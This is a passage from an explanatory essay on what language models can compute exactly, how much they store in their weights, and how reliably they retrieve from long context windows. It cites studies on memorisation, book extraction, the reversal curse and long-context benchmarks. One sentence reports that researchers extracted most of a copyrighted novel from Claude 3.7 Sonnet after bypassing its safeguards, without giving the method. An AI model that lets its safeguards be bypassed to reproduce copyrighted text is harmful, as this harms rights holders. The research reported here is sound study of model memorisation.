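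This is strong evidence that the standard objective was at fault, since the network's design stayed the same. It is weaker evidence that size doesn't help. Bai and colleagues cite Yang and colleagues (2023), who trained a 2-billion-parameter model on multiplication. Its accuracy levelled off at 95%, far above 1% but still not exact. Both remedies also require someone who already knows the right intermediate steps, which is easy for multiplication but often impossible for other tasks.

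*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) instead argues that the digits to be combined are far apart only because text arranges them in a line. If the products are laid out on a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. The argument is convincing about multiplication but is a weaker defence of language models, which receive numbers as a line of tokens unless an outside program lays them out, as Mohsenvand's Sketchpad does. On either explanation, the networks that failed were large enough for the task.

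### Exact computers in transformer weights

People can set a network's weights by hand instead of training it. In Papailiopoulos's contest, the smallest hand-coded transformer that correctly adds every pair of ten-digit numbers in a test of 10,000 sums has 10 parameters. The smallest trained one has 62. Papailiopoulos says hand-coded solutions can be smaller because they don't have to be ones that training could produce.

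A computer can run any program, not just addition. According to *Loom*, a more recent design in the same line, Giannou and colleagues showed in 2023 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can act as a simple general-purpose computer. They derived the weights analytically, without training. Their transformer is looped, meaning its output is fed back in as input so that the same layers run repeatedly.

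The machine executes one kind of instruction, SUBLEQ, short for "subtract and branch if less than or equal to zero". It subtracts one stored number from another, saves the result and, if the result is zero or negative, jumps to a different place in the program. This is enough to build any other operation. For example, a program can add 36 and 59 by subtracting 36 from 0 to get −36, then subtracting −36 from 59 to get 95. *Loom* extends the approach to a larger set of instructions and to programs written in C.

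In March 2026, the AI company Percepta published a faster version that works more like a language model, describing it as "a computer inside a transformer" (*Field Notes*, 2026). According to *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026), it has seven layers and represents each token as a list of 36 numbers, where GPT-J uses 4,096. Its weights implement an interpreter, a program that reads instructions one at a time and carries them out. Ordinary software can translate C programs into these instructions, which are in a low-level format called WebAssembly.

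To add 3 and 5, the model receives instructions to load 3, load 5, add and output the result. It then writes a log of the execution as tokens: 3, 5, 8, output 8, halt. It has no memory that it can overwrite, so when it needs a stored value, it looks back through the log for the most recent one.

Attention retrieves information from earlier tokens. Each earlier token has a key, the current position has a query, and their match score is their dot product, the sum of the products of their coordinates. Most language models use keys with dozens of coordinates or more and blend information from many tokens. Percepta's model uses keys with two coordinates and takes only the best match. Memory slot j can have the key (2j, −j²), and the query (i, 1) then looks up slot i. The score is 2ij − j², which equals i² − (i − j)², so it is highest when j = i. For a lookup of slot 3, slots 1 to 5 score 5, 8,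 9, 8 and 5.

Two coordinates also make the search fast. Each key is a point on a plane, and the best match is the point furthest in the direction of the query. That point must lie on the outer boundary, where a rubber band around all the points would touch them. If the software keeps the boundary points in order, it can find the right one by repeatedly ruling out about half of the candidates. With a million points on the boundary, this takes around 20 comparisons, whereas ordinary attention would score all million keys. Lookup time grows logarithmically with the length of the log.

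Tzamos reports that Percepta's transformer generates more than 30,000 tokens a second on an ordinary processor and correctly solved a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes. Each instruction takes at most five tokens, so the transformer runs at least 6,000 instructions a second. It is as exact as the hardware but gives up nearly all of the speed, since the same processor could run billions of instructions a second directly.

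The weights of Percepta's transformer were almost certainly constructed, like Giannou's, rather than trained, though the post is slightly confusing about this. Tzamos writes that the model "learns an interpreter", but also mentions "the compilation machinery we built for generating those weights". The post also guarantees that any correct program will run correctly, which would be hard to get from training. *The Internalization of Computation*, a commentary on the project, states plainly that Percepta compiled the interpreter into the weights. Percepta's transformer also isn't a general language model, and cannot hold a conversation or decide which program to run.

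Sah came closer to giving an ordinary language model an exact calculator by widening two existing models, Granite 4.2 3B and Qwen 3.5 4B, and putting arithmetic circuits with computed weights in the added space. On 1,200 addition, subtraction and multiplication problems with numbers of up to six digits, the models scored 99.17% and 100% without calling an outside program. Their performance on tests of ordinary language stayed about the same. Standard fine-tuning on 12,800 arithmetic examples got the same models to only 42% and 62%.

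The remaining 0.83% of errors in Granite came from the chip's number format. In Sah's circuits, whether to carry depends on whether a value is above or below the midpoint between two whole numbers, so an error smaller than 0.5 does no harm. The 16-bit format common in AI keeps only two or three significant decimal digits, and in the worst case its rounding errors exceed 0.5. With 32-bit numbers in the circuit, Granite also reached 100%. Hardware precision can therefore matter, but only once the network has an exact method.

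### What a network can express and what training finds

A function is expressible if some setting of a network's weights computes it, and learnable if training reaches such a setting. Each hand-built computer proves something only about its own design. People often take these constructions as proof that current models fail only because of how companies train them, which goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Percepta's transformer, for example, depends on two-coordinate keys and on taking the single best match. Tzamos says the team is still exploring how much the two-coordinate restriction would limit a large trained model.

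Sah avoids this objection by using ordinary pretrained models, though only for short numbers and with some added width. The comparison with fine-tuning is less persuasive because the fine-tuning lasted only 400 training steps. Its scores were low, but longer training might have raised them considerably.

The multiplication study distinguishes more clearly between what a network can hold and what it can learn, because standard training missed a solution that the same two-layer network could hold. Gradient descent, the usual training method, which makes small corrections to the weights, also found the solution once it had a better target. In the contest, training produced a 62-parameter network that passed every test, after people and their coding assistants had tried many designs, number formats and orders of practice. In both cases, what the network could learn depended heavily on how much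 of the problem someone had solved before training began.

Further training can also damage an exact solution. In weight-space programming, which *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) examines, a language model writes another network's weights directly. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) applied this to small game-playing networks. The written networks played new levels well, but networks of the same design failed when trained from scratch. A single standard reinforcement learning update, which adjusts weights according to success in the game, removed most of a written network's ability.

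The paper describes such networks as programs in network form. In 21 written models for language tasks from earlier work, 99% of the weights were exactly zero, and most of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two. Training tends not to produce such regular weights and can easily disturb them. This evidence comes from games and small language tasks, so it may not apply to arithmetic circuits in a large model. If it does, a company that wanted a built-in calculator would have to add it after all other training or freeze its weights while the rest of the model trained.

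## How much can a model store in its weights?

A model can work out a sum it has never seen, but without tools it can give a stranger's date of birth only if training left that date in the weights. A computer stores the weights exactly, but the file doesn't contain the training text itself, so the model can recall only as much of that text as the weights preserve.

### Measuring capacity with random data

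Ordinary text is a poor guide to how much a model has stored, because a model can often predict a sentence it never memorised. It may know the grammar or the subject, or be able to work out a sum in the sentence. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, avoided this problem by training models on random tokens, which follow no pattern, so a model can predict them only if it has stored them.

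Each sequence had 64 tokens, and each token was one of 2,048 equally likely possibilities. Since 2,048 is 2 to the power of 11, it takes 11 bits to specify a token and 704 bits to specify a sequence. A trained model gives the correct token some probability p, and that token then costs only −log₂ p bits to specify. The number of bits stored about a sequence x is the saving:

stored bits = 704 − (−log₂ p(x))

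If a model gives every correct token a probability of one half, each token takes 1 bit to encode and the whole sequence takes 64, so the model has stored 640 of the 704 bits. Morris and colleagues added up the stored bits over all the sequences and repeated the experiment with larger and larger datasets. The total rose at first and then levelled off, and they took the highest value as the model's capacity.

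The measured capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Models that used 16-bit numbers averaged 3.51 bits and models that used 32-bit numbers averaged 3.83, so doubling the size of the file added only 9% to what it could hold. The capacity measurements used models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters, although the study is often described as covering models of 500,000 to 1.5 billion. The larger models were used to test whether an outsider could tell which texts had been in the training data. The capacity figure is a lower bound, since training may fail to find weights that would store more, much as it failed to find the weights that would multiply correctly.

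### Facts need many repetitions

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people, which are a more natural thing to remember than random tokens. A typical biography gave a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject, an employer and a place of work. They drew these from lists of known length, so they could calculate how much information each detail contained. For example, there were 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 possible birth dates, so each date contained about 16 bits.

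Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when training presented each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit when it did so 100 times. Storing a birth date therefore took about 8 parameters in the first case and 16 in the second. A single pass through the training data can present the same fact many times. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a large crawl of the web might present the capital of the United States a million times.

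The models had stored more than strings of words. After some further training, they could answer questions about the people and compare their birthdays.

What a model remembers depends on the other text in its training data as well as on how often a fact appears. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, models stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge at 100 exposures per fact as they did without the junk. At 1,000 exposures, the loss was only a factor of 1.3. Putting a marker in front of the useful text, much like the name of a reliable website, reduced the twentyfold loss to a twofold one.

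### Why the estimates differ

Published figures range from less than 1 bit per parameter to nearly 4, partly because researchers trained their models for different lengths of time. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) repeated the random-token test on a model with 2.2 million parameters and measured 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 training steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000.

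Tan and colleagues also found that a small detail of a network can lower its measured capacity. They mainly studied adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a finished model, which stored 2 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter. An adapter on a network with random weights measured only 0.71 bits, because the scores in that network's last layer were too small to give any token a probability above about 2%, whatever the adapter had stored. When they let training adjust a single number that multiplied the scores, the measurement rose to 3.23 bits.

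*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) gives the low end of the range, about 0.785 bits per parameter, measured in two-layer networks that learned one random label per example. Song and Ye measured this for their own experiments on when networks start to generalise, and there is little reason to apply the figure to large language models.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues pose a more serious challenge in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (2026), arguing that earlier researchers trained too briefly and tuned their settings too little. They looked for the smallest one-layer model that could memorise a list of random facts perfectly, allowing up to 40,000 exposures. The width of the network (how many numbers it uses to represent each token) had to grow only with the logarithm of the number of facts. Capacity therefore grew exponentially with width, which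 sounds like far more than 2 bits per parameter.

However, most of the storage was in the embedding table, which holds the model's initial representation of each token. Every person or place in the facts had its own token, and so its own row in the table. To memorise 49,920 facts, the network needed about 316,000 weights in the table and only 4,617 outside it. Counting all the weights, the six largest datasets gave between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter, with signs of levelling off. This seems to support Allen-Zhu and Li's figure more than refute it.

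*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) also suggests that the embedding table affects how much a network can memorise. A network memorised 16 kinds of relation at a width of 128 when training could adjust the table, but needed a width of at least 512 when the table was frozen at random values.

How much a model can store also depends on the precision of its weights. Companies often store weights with fewer bits to save memory. Allen-Zhu and Li found that cutting a finished model to 8 bits per weight did no harm, but cutting it to 4 bits left only 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, instead trained models at low precision from the start, with most weights limited to three values. At 25 million parameters, such a model ended up with 9% of the knowledge of an ordinary one, although its perplexity, a standard measure of how badly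 a model predicts text, was only about 1.6 times as high. It had stored much more earlier in training and then lost it. A different training schedule nearly tripled what it kept, so the loss was mostly due to how the model was trained rather than to a limit of three-valued weights.

A model seems able to store roughly 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter if it sees each fact many times during training. For information of any kind, 3.6 bits per parameter seems a generous estimate.

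### A trillion parameters

At the generous rate of 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could hold 450 GB. Its weights take up 2 TB at 16 bits each, so the model would use less than a quarter of the file's capacity. It would hold 250 GB at 2 bits per parameter, and just under 90 GB at the 0.7 bits that remained after compression to 4-bit weights.

Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. At roughly four characters per token, that is 60 TB of text, over 130 times what a trillion-parameter model could hold at the generous rate. This ratio overstates the gap, because text is repetitive and compresses well. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that English carries about one bit of information per character. That would reduce the 60 TB to 7.5 TB, which is still about 17 times what the weights could store.

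All of this is extrapolation. A trillion-parameter model is 50,000 times as large as the largest model whose capacity Morris and colleagues measured. They also trained their models to full capacity, while a commercial model is trained on much of its text only a few times and must use some of its weights for grammar, reasoning and other skills. Still, a trillion-parameter model can't store all of its training data unless the measured rates are wrong by more than a factor of ten.

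### What models keep

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tests which facts models store, using 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity. The answers can't be deduced. One type of question asks for the founding year of a little-known institution. Another asks for a computer scientist's field and one real piece of evidence, such as a paper title. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters couldn't reliably answer this second type for researchers with 10 to 50 citations.

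Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size raised the score by roughly the same amount. One would expect this pattern if larger models simply add rarer and rarer facts to those that smaller models store. Size explained 91% of the variation in scores. Li had removed questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, which probably makes the relationship look tidier than it is.

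A model's release date made almost no difference to its recall of obscure facts. Li found no significant improvement in newer models over older ones of the same size, even though the newer ones reason much better. A model can learn a general method for addition instead of memorizing many worked examples, but it has to store a founding year because no method can produce it. Developers who want broader recall therefore mostly have to add parameters.

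A model can store a fact and still fail to recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the passage that precedes it in the article. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four ordinary questions about it. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them without reasoning first. With reasoning, they still failed on 11–12%.

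The definitions partly explain the gap, because a model needed one success out of two to count as having encoded a fact and four out of four to count as knowing it. But the gap was much larger for rare facts than for popular ones, which the definitions don't explain. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited. Of the encoded facts, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones.

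Calderon and colleagues compare a model's failure to recall a fact it has encoded to having a name on the tip of one's tongue. In models designed to reason, writing out some thoughts before answering recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that the model could not recall directly. A hard disk, by contrast, retrieves a file that nobody has opened for ten years as readily as one from this morning.

### Whole novels from memory

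A few texts are so common that models store them nearly word for word. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. They counted the passage as memorised if that probability was at least 0.1%.

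That threshold is more demanding than it sounds, because a model that gave each correct token a 90% chance would produce all 50 only 0.5% of the time. As a check, the researchers also tested the models on books published after their training. The only passages that met the threshold were copyright notices and popular quotations, which appear in many other places.

On average, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of passages from a collection of nearly 200,000 books. Researchers could recover less than 2% of the text of most of the 200 books they examined closely. Yet the model had memorised almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Given the first few words of *Harry Potter*, it wrote a nearly perfect copy of all 304 pages. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), a follow-up paper, reports that the first sentence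 of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* was enough to produce hundreds of pages of the novel.

A model with 70 billion parameters has room for the other books. It could hold about 31 GB at the generous rate, and a novel of 450,000 characters needs only 56 kilobytes at one bit per character. The difference is probably repetition, because people quote, excerpt and copy famous novels all over the web. Cooper and colleagues caution that researchers do not fully understand why models memorise some texts and not others.

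Commercial models have memorised books too. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports tests from August and September 2025 in which simply asking for the same *Harry Potter* book recovered 76.8% of it from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8% after the researchers bypassed its safeguards, while GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter, at 4%. These were the best cases. Most of their attempts, which covered eleven books still in copyright, recovered 10% or less.

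The scores count long stretches of nearly identical text, so a model's output can score very high despite changed words and missing passages. Few people could recite a novel half as well. But anyone who needs the exact wording would still have to check the output against a real copy, and the output doesn't show where it differs from the original.

### Searching in reverse

A database of bands and venues can be searched by either column, but a language model trained on "A is B" often fails to complete "B is" with A. Berglund and colleagues described this failure in 2023 and called it the reversal curse. For example, training a model on the sentence "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club" raises the score of "Boardwalk" after a sentence that begins with Oasis, but not the score of "Oasis" after one that begins with the Boardwalk.

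The reversal curse has weakened but persists. Calderon and colleagues found that, for facts GPT-5 had encoded, it could answer 82.9% of questions asked in the direction of the original text and 74% of those asked in reverse. When GPT-5 reasoned before answering, the gap fell from 9 percentage points to 2.

Reverse questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models hold the association in both directions and only have trouble producing the answer. A simpler explanation is that a multiple-choice question about the Boardwalk includes the name Oasis among the options, so the model can start from each band and check where it first played, which is the easy direction. Reasoning may help in the same way, by letting the model list candidates and test them.

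Experiments on smaller models fit that reading. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) traces the problem to word order, since the models had learned that one relation was the inverse of another. Training on both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly equal. But in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined the internals of models that had overcome the reversal curse and found signs that they stored each fact twice, as separate entries, rather than as one entry that worked both ways.

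There may be less demanding remedies for the reversal curse. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the training data for a one-billion-parameter model and raised its success on reversed facts from near zero to 50%. That is impressive for a model that never saw the reversed facts, though a database with a 50% success rate would be useless.

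### Knowing what it doesn't know

A database returns nothing when it has no entry for a name, but a language model always has a highest-scoring next token, so it needs to learn when to decline. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tests this with AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions that models answer without looking anything up. The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so it ranges from −100 to 100 and refusals don't change it. A model that gets 60% right and 40% wrong scores 20, while one that gets 30% right and declines the rest scores 30.

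When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero, which means they were wrong almost as often as right. The highest accuracy on the firm's *All evaluations* page has risen from 57% (GPT-5.5) in an earlier version to 79% (Claude Fable 5.2) in the current one. The firm revised the questions between the two versions, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the improvement is probably real. If Li is right that recall at a given size has barely changed, much of the improvement presumably came from larger models.

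The firm also reports how often a model gives a wrong answer, instead of declining, when it doesn't give a right one. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, 4%, though neither is the model that stores the most facts. LFM3-1.7B is next, at 8%. It has under 2 billion parameters, so it can't store very much, but it usually declines when it doesn't have the answer. Declining to answer is evidently a separate skill from storing many facts, and it takes far fewer parameters.

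### Comparison with human memory

The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 that an adult remembers about a billion bits, the figure Bostrom used. Landauer used experiments on how much people retained from reading text or looking at pictures to calculate a rate of one or two bits per second, then extended it over a lifetime, allowing for forgetting. By this estimate, a trillion-parameter model that can store 3.6 trillion bits has 3,600 times the memory of a person.

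Landauer's estimate has several weaknesses, most of which make it too low. It covers what people can show in a memory test, and leaves out most of what it takes to ride a bicycle or recognise a friend's walk. It also assumes that people learn and remember throughout life as they do in a laboratory session. The two quantities being compared are not quite the same, since Landauer estimated what people actually retain, while Morris and colleagues measured the most that a network can hold. Still, even if Landauer's estimate was too low by a factor of 100, the model would hold 36 times as much as a person.

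"Superhuman recall" is a fair description of a leading model's breadth, since no person could answer obscure questions about medicine, law, football and Byzantine history as well. But the model needed more repetition to learn than a person does. The networks in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments needed hundreds of exposures, while people can remember a piece of news after hearing it once.

A model's exact recall is superhuman only for text that is common enough in its training data. For most books, it is closer to a well-read person who remembers the plot. Whether a model can tell what it doesn't know varies so much between products that size doesn't predict it. An argument that assumes an AI with perfect recall needs the model to have broad knowledge, recall it exactly and know what it doesn't know, but the weights reliably supply only broad knowledge.

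### Lookup tables inside the network

Since a model's breadth of knowledge depends on its number of parameters, designers have looked for ways to add parameters without slowing the model. Most large models already use one such method, a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks of weights. Allen-Zhu and Li found that an ordinary network stored only 1.3 times as much as a 32-expert model of the same total size, even though the 32-expert model used just 8.8% of its weights for each token. Consistent with this, Li found that the total number of parameters predicted such models' scores better than the number used for each token.

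Memory layers match queries to keys, as attention does, but they search a table learned in training instead of the earlier tokens. The table can be very large because the model reads only a few rows per token. In 2024, researchers at Meta built memory layers with up to 128 billion parameters. Models with these layers outperformed ordinary models that used more than twice as much computation, with the largest gains on factual questions.

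DeepSeek's Engram, published in January 2026, does without the search. It converts the last two or three tokens into row numbers with a fixed formula and reads those rows directly, and the network then computes how much weight to give them. DeepSeek compared a 27-billion-parameter Engram model with a mixture of experts that had the same number of parameters and used the same amount of computation. The Engram model scored 3.4 percentage points higher on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 5 points higher on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. According to DeepSeek, the scores improved because the early layers no longer have to piece together familiar names and phrases, which leaves more of the network free for other work.

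Both designs count as native memory, because their tables consist of trained weights that the model reads during an ordinary forward pass. Each row holds numbers learned in training rather than a sentence that someone could look up and correct, as in a database. In Engram, different phrases can share a row. Its rows also depend on the wording of the text, so "Oasis" and "the Boardwalk" lead to different places in the table. Engram therefore seems unlikely to fix the reversal curse unless training stores the fact in both places.

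## Is the context window an exact working memory?

A model that never memorised a novel in training can still quote from it if a user pastes the text into the context window. Training compresses trillions of tokens into a fixed number of weights, but the KV cache gets a new entry for every token the model reads. Several leading models now accept a million tokens at once, enough for about nine novels.

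The context window resembles a computer's lossless storage in that an uncompressed cache keeps an entry for every token. However, the model can access those entries only through attention, which works very differently from reading a memory address.

### How attention reads the cache

Each layer of an ordinary model scores its query against all the stored keys, as Percepta's transformer does, but it then blends the values of all the tokens instead of taking only the best match. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives the standard formula:

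output = softmax(qKᵀ / √d) V

Here q is the query, K holds the keys, V holds the values, and d is the number of coordinates in a key. Softmax gives a token with score s a weight of e^s divided by the sum of e^score over all the tokens, so the weights add up to 1. The output is the weighted average of the values.

Every token gets some weight, so the other tokens can together outweigh the right one. Suppose the right token scores 10 points higher than each of the others. With 1,000 other tokens, it gets 96% of the weight. With a million, it gets 2%, and it would need a lead of about 17 points to get back to 96%. Real scores are much less uniform, and a model makes many such lookups in every pass, so a weak signal in one may be recovered in another. But the example shows how a longer context can make a fact harder to find even though the cache still holds it.

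Near-duplicates cause a different problem. If eight passages match a query equally well, each gets an eighth of the attention weight, and the model receives a blend of all eight, whereas a database would return eight separate rows.

The model also writes each cache entry before it processes any later text. Singh describes the cache as "write-once per token and read-forever". If a question follows a long contract, the model computes the contract's entries without using the question.

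Even when a model finds the right passage, it may fail to use it properly. *Beyond the Needle's Illusion* (2026) therefore proposes testing whether a model can find evidence separately from whether it can use it, with similar but irrelevant material nearby.

### What the cache costs

Each layer runs several attention lookups side by side, which engineers call heads. The size of the cache follows from a short formula:

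bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per value

The factor of 2 counts both the key and the value that the model stores. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head size of 128 and 2 bytes per number, which gives 327,680 bytes, or about 328 KB, per token. A million tokens would take 328 GB, more than twice the 140 GB of the model's weights and more than four of Nvidia's 80 GB H100 chips can hold. The plain text would take about 4 MB, so the cache would be about 82,000 times larger. Meta did not design this model for a million tokens, but caches of this size are why designers had to find methods that use less memory.

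Most of that space holds the network's interpretation of the text. For the word "she", for instance, the later layers may store which character it refers to.

Models can save space by letting attention heads share keys and values. In the older Llama 2 13B, each of the 40 query heads had its own keys and values, which took 0.82 MB per token. Llama 3 70B is much larger but uses less than half as much memory per token, because its 64 query heads share 8 sets of keys and values. Google's Gemma 4 goes further. Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* describes a mix of local and global layers, in which the global layers have only four key-value heads and use the same numbers for keys and values.

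The Chinese company DeepSeek has made the largest reported cuts to the cache. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that its models' cache for a million tokens is about 2% of the size of the cache in a common design with 8 heads of size 128. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a cache of 890 bytes per token, 1/437 of what the company's first model needed. In V4.1-Flash, several layers share one cache, each number in it has only 4 bits, and most layers read only the highest-scoring entries. Apart from a fixed amount for the most recent text, a million tokens then take 0.89 GB, which is still over 200 times the size of the text.

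Some of these savings make the memory less exact. Singh separates methods that leave the model's output unchanged, such as storing a shared opening passage once for many users, from those that lose information. Storing each number in 4 bits loses detail, and eviction, which deletes entries that seem unimportant, cannot be undone. One eviction method nearly matches the full cache's average scores while keeping a quarter of the entries or fewer. But if a task depends on details that could be anywhere in the text, accuracy can collapse once the model keeps too few entries.

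DeepSeek's method of reading only the best-scoring entries is less destructive, since the rest stay in the cache and a later query can still select them. DeepSeek reports that 4-bit storage caused only marginal losses and that the new model performs better overall than its predecessor. So a model can perform well with compression, but an average score is weak evidence that a particular clause in a long contract has survived.

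### Finding one sentence, or the third of eight

The simplest test of a long context is to hide one odd sentence in a long, unrelated text and ask the model about it. Early long-context models could fail even easy versions of this test. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) found that models did best when the answer was near the beginning or end of the input. When it was in the middle, GPT-3.5 sometimes did worse than with no documents at all. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) describes the single-sentence test as largely saturated on recent models, so it no longer separates good models from bad ones.

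A high score on that test is not good evidence of exact memory. *Context Rot*, a 2025 study of 18 models by the database company Chroma, found that the models became less reliable as the input grew, even when they only had to copy a series of repeated words, which is one of the easiest tasks for a computer's memory.

A harder test, MRCR, uses a long artificial conversation in which the user makes the same request several times. As LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* explains, the model has to retrieve one particular response. In the eight-needle version, the user might ask for a poem about rain eight times and then ask to see the third poem again. All eight match the description, so the model has to tell them apart by their order.

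In March 2026, models that accepted a million tokens differed enormously on this version. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) gives scores of 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 24.5% for Gemini 3 Pro at a million tokens, and 36.6% for GPT-5.4 between 512,000 and a million. Later models did far better, as the results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement and on Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* page show:

| Model | MRCR, 256,000–512,000 tokens | MRCR, 512,000–1 million tokens |
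|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 66.3% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 96.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 98.5% | 98.1% |

The programmer Simon Willison suggested that OpenAI may have overcome one of the long-standing challenges of long context windows, and on this test that seems about right. Within a year, the best score near a million tokens rose from 76% to 98%, and the drop at longer lengths almost disappeared.

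It is less clear how far the improvement carries over to other tasks. OpenAI reports each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort, and Meta ran Muse Spark 1.3 at a higher setting than 1.2. A model that reasons can list the candidates and count them before answering, which a single lookup cannot do. Developers can also train for the task directly. *Beyond Reward Engineering* describes a training set that mixes conversations on many topics and asks for the K-th one on a given topic, a task very similar to MRCR.

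Even 96.3% accuracy falls short of exact recall. If each lookup had that chance of success and errors were independent, a job needing twenty equally hard lookups would succeed 47% of the time. This estimate is pessimistic, because most lookups are easier than picking the third of eight near-identical requests. But a short program could split up the conversation and return the third match every time.

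### Matching by meaning and tracking changes

Both kinds of test usually let the model match words in the question with words in the text. A 2025 benchmark by Modarressi and colleagues removes these matches. For example, the text might mention that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks who has been to Dresden. To find the right sentence, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. GPT-4o answered 99% of such questions correctly in short texts but only 70% in texts of 32,000 tokens.

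*Beyond Reward Engineering*, published in June 2026, says that models still rely heavily on shared words to retrieve information, but the studies it cites for this are from 2025 or earlier, so they don't cover the models with the best MRCR scores. The launch tables for GPT-6 Astra and Muse Spark 1.3 list only MRCR under long context, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists only a programming benchmark. The newest models have probably also improved at matching by meaning, but there is much less evidence for this than for their ability to pick out the third poem.

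Matching by meaning matters most when someone loads a whole archive and wants the document that best answers a question. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) tests this with up to 10,000 documents, each labelled with a four-digit code, and the model answers by giving the code of the document it chooses. The small model in the study normally handles 32,000 tokens, so it also has to work with collections far larger than any it trained on. The paper notes that earlier retrieval research had largely overlooked this requirement.

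Changing values cause a different problem. When a program changes a stock count from 40 to 37, the new number replaces the old one in memory, whereas a KV cache adds new entries without replacing old ones. If a long log gives the stock of bolts 200 times, all 200 entries remain and match a query about bolts. The model has to favour the latest entry, or calculate the current stock if the log records only additions and withdrawals.

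GraphWalks tests something similar. The context contains a huge list of links between randomly named points. In one version, the model has to name every point that links directly to a given one. In the other, it has to follow links outward for several steps, updating its record of where it has been. A score of 100 means no missing points and no wrong ones. Agentpedia, citing Anthropic's own figures, reports that Claude Mythos 5, a model from June 2026, scored 97.5 on the direct version and 79.4 on the multi-step one at a million tokens. At 256,000 tokens, its multi-step score was 91.1. The model could find scattered links almost perfectly, but was less accurate when each lookup depended on the ones before it.

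### Why a model forgets what it has read

When an ordinary language model reads a text, it adds entries to its cache but does not change its weights, which change only through separate training.

A model can learn within a conversation. If a user explains a company's odd accounting rules and works through ten examples, the model may apply the rules correctly to an eleventh, because the explanation and examples are in its context. In a new conversation, the model has the same weights, but the explanation and examples are no longer in its context.

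The hardware doesn't force this forgetting. DeepSeek's software, for example, can keep part of a cache on a solid-state drive and reuse it when another request begins with the same text. But saving a cache only lets the old conversation continue, without adding what the model worked out there to its general knowledge. A conversation that never ended would also eventually fill the window.

When the window fills, the software usually asks the model to summarise the work so far and continues from the summary. OpenAI acknowledges that such a summary may lose useful details, such as the reason an attempted fix didn't work. GPT-6 Astra can instead keep notes and search its earlier context when it runs in OpenAI's coding program. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 improves its output by using its own notes. In both cases, the notes are part of the system rather than the model.

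Losing intermediate work can greatly reduce a model's performance. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software and 99.9% with OpenAI's, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations. The better run was also cheaper, at $19,000 instead of $26,000. Both runs used the same weights, but OpenAI's software changes two settings at once, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from keeping the reasoning.

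### Can a model keep learning?

The obvious remedy is to keep training the model on what it reads, which researchers call continual learning. The main difficulty is that new training tends to damage old knowledge. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated this in 1989 with a small network. They trained it on sums that included a 1, such as 1 + 5, until it got them all right, and then on sums that included a 2. It forgot the first set as it learned the second. They called the effect catastrophic interference, though most researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting. Researchers are still trying to prevent it, and *Combating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Domain Adaptation via Knowledge Recasting* (2026) is one of many recent papers on the problem.

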